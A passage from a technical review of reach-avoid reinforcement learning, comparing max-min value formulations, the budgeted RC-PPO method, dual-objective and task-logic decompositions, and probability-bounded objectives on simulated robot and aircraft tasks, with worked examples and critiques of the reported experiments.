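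They simulate the learned policy from a state before trusting the prediction. With an accurate simulator, this removes false successes, and for the cars it left false-failure rates of 2.5% and 4.8%. The same check can supervise another policy. Before each action, the program simulates taking that action and then switching to the reach-avoid policy, and it blocks the action if the reach-avoid policy would fail.

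### Adding a budget to the state

For reading 5 in environments without randomness, So and colleagues add cost to the max-min score through two extra state variables: the yes-or-no record of past collisions, and a budget that starts at a chosen value and falls by the cost of each step. The robot succeeds if, at some step, it is on the mat, has never collided and has not exceeded the budget.

Their score at each step is the largest of three numbers: the target margin, a term that is negative until a collision and positive from then on, and minus the remaining budget. The score of a run is the lowest of these over time. Because the collision term stays positive, the formula no longer has to include the worst failure margin so far. The lowest cost from a state is the smallest starting budget for which the best score is zero or negative. If one safe route costs 10 and another 20, a budget of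 12 permits only the first, and a budget below 10 permits neither.

RC-PPO adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. It first trains one policy on many random budgets, then finds the smallest workable budget for each starting state by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

To show why they avoid a weighted sum, So and colleagues give an example with two equally likely starting places, A and B. The last column shows a variation on it.

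| Start and action | Leads to | Cost | Their reward | Reward with equal bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | a goal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A, right | another goal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B, left | a third goal | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B, right | a dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under reading 5, the agent should go left from both places, since that always reaches a goal at the lowest cost. Suppose it instead maximises reward − w × cost. From A, left is at least as good only if 10 − 10w ≥ 20 − 20w, or w ≥ 1. From B, it is at least as good only if 20 − 30w ≥ 0, or w ≤ 2/3, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

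A limit on the average cost does no better. If the limit is 20, which is the cost of the correct policy, the agent gets the highest average reward by going right from A and going left from B two-thirds of the time. That reward is 16.7, compared with 15 for the correct policy.

A different reward would give the right answer, as So and colleagues admit, but they argue that a designer would have to know the best policy to build it. In this example, the designer would not need to know it. The conflict arises because the goal with the lower cost from A gives only half the reward of the one with the higher cost. If every goal gives a reward of 20, going left is better from A for any positive w and from B for any w below 2/3.

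The same approach works more generally when nothing is random, there is no discount and a collision ends the run. Every goal gives the same bonus, which must be larger than the smallest total penalty on any safe route to a goal, from every state where success is possible. The designer can set the bonus using an upper limit on these penalties, without knowing the routes.

### Pendulum costs and 75 weightings

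So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, controlling a hopping robot, controlling a running robot, steering a point among hazards, flying a drone through wind, and flying a fixed-wing aircraft. They compared it with ordinary learning algorithms that maximise a weighted sum, two methods with cost limits, and a goal-reaching method that ignores cost. When the only positive reward was a bonus at the goal, RC-PPO had the highest success rate on all six tasks. With additional rewards for getting closer to the goal, the best of the other methods succeeded about as often as RC-PPO but at higher cost.

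On the pendulum, RC-PPO, RESPO (one of the methods with cost limits) and ordinary PPO with a cost weight of 0.1 all had success rates of 100%. Their average costs, measured with noise added to the actions after training, are listed below.

| Method | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO, cost weight 0.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |

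RC-PPO learned to swing the pendulum back and forth, which takes longer but needs less energy. Without noise, its cost was 64% lower than PPO's, but with large noise it was only 12% lower.

The pendulum has no unsafe region, so these figures only measure reaching the target and saving energy. PPO's discount may also explain part of the gap. PPO received a bonus of 20 and lost 0.1 for each unit of energy, with γ = 0.99. If PPO receives the bonus only once, arriving ten steps later can reduce its discounted value by as much as 1.9, which is equivalent to 19 units of energy. A slow, low-energy swing may therefore not maximize the discounted sum, and a discount factor closer to 1 would have made the comparison fairer.

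To check whether better weights would close the gap, PPO was trained with 75 weightings, combining five goal bonuses from 2 to 20,000, five penalties from 1 to 10,000 for each step outside the target, and cost weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. RC-PPO beat the best trade-offs between success rate and cost that any of these weightings achieved, so ordinary tuning is unlikely to have closed the gap.

The search was narrower than its 75 weightings suggest, though. Multiplying all three numbers in a weighting by ten does not change which policy is best, so there are only 43 different objectives. Each penalizes time at a rate equal to at least 0.1 units of cost per step, though the task itself has no time penalty. None includes a collision penalty, and So and colleagues don't name the task they used.

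RC-PPO also needs some tuning. It uses a target margin of −300 throughout the target set so that discounting does not turn a successful run's value positive. On the pendulum, the margin elsewhere is 100 times the squared angle and can reach about 987. With these margins and γ = 0.99, the RC-PPO theorem guarantees a negative value only for runs that reach the target within about 26 steps. This is a worst-case bound, and the trained policy did succeed.

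They also point out that two policies that can't reach the goal may have the same value even if one is unsafe. So a robot whose budget is too small to reach the mat may have no reason to avoid the tables.

### Staying safe after arrival and visiting several targets

Some designers, including Weihing and Eivazi, also count collisions after arrival as failures. *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) studies this stricter task, where the agent must reach the target and never collide, before or after arrival.

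The best action can now depend on the past. A robot that has already visited the mat should avoid a risky doorway, while one that has not may need to go through it. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the robot needs to remember only its best target margin and its worst failure margin so far.

They also show how to find the best value with two simpler calculations. The first finds, for each state, the best worst-case failure margin the robot can maintain forever. The second solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem, but replaces the target margin with the larger of the original and this number. For example, a robot may cross the mat too fast to stop before a stairwell. Its target margin is −0.2, but the best failure margin it can maintain is 0.3, so the new target margin is 0.3 and the crossing doesn't count as an arrival.

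They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, an F-16 aircraft, a robot among hazards and a running robot, using 1,000 test runs. They compared it with ten others, including algorithms with penalties or cost limits, the methods of Hsu and colleagues and So and colleagues, and methods based on formal logic or several rewards. The new method came first or second on every task, including a companion task of reaching two targets. Most of the other methods often completed one half of a task, but few completed both. Some were designed for easier tasks in which collisions after arrival don't matter.

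A 2026 follow-up by Sharpless, So and colleagues, *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, extends the idea to tasks such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". The method works backwards from the last leg, whose value becomes part of the target margin for the leg before it. The robot therefore counts as having reached A only if it can still get safely to B. Targets in a fixed order need one value per leg, and a simulated vehicle reliably visited up to 128 of them. If the order is free, the method needs a value for every possible set of remaining targets, or 1,023 values for ten targets.

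The harder simulated tasks were herding, package delivery and moving objects with a robot arm. The new method had the highest success rate on all three, over three training runs and 256 starting positions. It was compared with PPO rewarded with the max-min score, a version of PPO with memory, a planning method, and a learning method that tracks progress through the task as an extra state. Sharpless and colleagues also ran herding and package delivery with small drones and a four-legged robot.

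Distance margins can lead an agent to reach its target and then move far away to increase its safety margin. Sharpless and colleagues mostly used margins with only two values, such as inside and outside, and used distance-like ones only for targets that the agent rarely reached. Because these margins gave little information about distance, much of the improvement probably comes from splitting a long task into short legs.

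### When outcomes are random

The theory behind these methods mostly assumes that each action has a single, predictable result. With random outcomes, a program can average the scores, but the average margin is not a probability of success. Suppose one route clears every table by 10 cm in 95% of runs and overlaps one by 2 cm in the other 5%. Another clears them by 50 cm in 60% of runs and overlaps one by 30 cm in 40%. If the mat is large enough not to affect the score, the averages are

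first route: 0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 0.02 = −0.094

second route: 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.18.

A lower score is better, so the robot takes the route that fails 40% of the time. If the score is instead −1 for every success and 1 for every failure, its average is 1 − 2 × P(success), which ranks policies correctly under reading 2 (highest reach-avoid probability). But this score contains no more information about distance than a bonus at the mat.

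Averaging inside the Bellman equation adds another error. Suppose the robot is 2 m from the mat with a failure margin of −0.1, and its next state has a value of −0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average next value is −0.2, so the equation gives max{−0.1, min{2, −0.2}} = −0.1, which appears to indicate success. But the two possible runs score −0.1 and 0.1, so the average score is 0 and the robot fails half the time.

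Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for random dynamics, and tested their method with noise instead. On the running robot, its peak success rate in the stricter reach-avoid task was 8% to 22% higher than the next best method's, up to a moderate noise level. With more noise, all the methods did equally badly. These figures use the best of three training runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliably each method learns.

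Pan and colleagues obtain a guaranteed probability by choosing the margins differently. The failure margin is a constant M in the failure set and −M elsewhere. The target margin is −M in the target set and any positive function elsewhere. Their equation for a given policy is

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ × expected V(s′) } }.

If V(s) is negative, the policy's reach-avoid probability from s is provably at least −V(s)/M. Suppose the next step takes the robot onto the mat with probability 0.9 and into a table with probability 0.1. Then V(s) = γ × (−0.9M + 0.1M) = −0.8γM. At γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees a probability of at least 79%, while the true probability is 90%.

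Delay weakens the guarantee further. If the robot is certain to arrive after 100 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. To correct for the delay, the program estimates the average discount over successful runs and divides the guaranteed probability by it. This gives a better estimate, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

Outside both sets, this equation gives the smaller of the target margin and γ times the expected next value. Apart from this upper limit and the reversed sign, it is the Bellman equation for a discounted sum with a goal bonus of M, an equal collision penalty and no step cost. The upper limit matters only in states from which the policy does badly, where the target margin can still indicate how far the robot is from the goal.

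Pan and colleagues compared this form with a plain discounted bonus of 1, correcting for delay in both and giving both the same amount of training. The table gives the success rates.

| Objective | Running robot | Hopping robot | Point among hazards | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted bonus | 43.9% | 32.2% | 45.3% | 47.1% |
| Max-min form | 79.9% | 94.3% | 78.2% | 87.6% |

This comparison is the closest to a like-for-like test in any of these papers. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the bonus provides feedback, and the similarity of the two equations supports that explanation. They did not test a discounted bonus with added distance rewards, which might have removed much of the difference.

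Their complete method also minimises cost. With the same amount of training, it succeeded more often than RC-PPO on two tasks without noise, with rates of 78.5% against 62.3% for the point among hazards and 88.7% against 74.0% for the aircraft. On the hopping and running robots, with 10% noise in the actions, they report that it had lower costs and higher success rates than RC-PPO, PPO and three methods with cost limits. In that comparison, RC-PPO received twice as much training, and the methods without a max-min objective used distance rewards.

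The required probability p is not a strict requirement in these experiments. On the hopping robot, the agent stayed almost still at p = 0. At any p from 0.1 to 0.7, it usually reached the goal at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply with little gain in success. Reading 5 with p = 0.1 allows an agent to fail nine times in ten if that saves energy, but this agent usually succeeded because its training updates keep raising the success rate after it meets the requirement. The convergence theorem covers only locally optimal policies for an approximate objective, so a designer who needs a 90% success rate still has to measure it after training.
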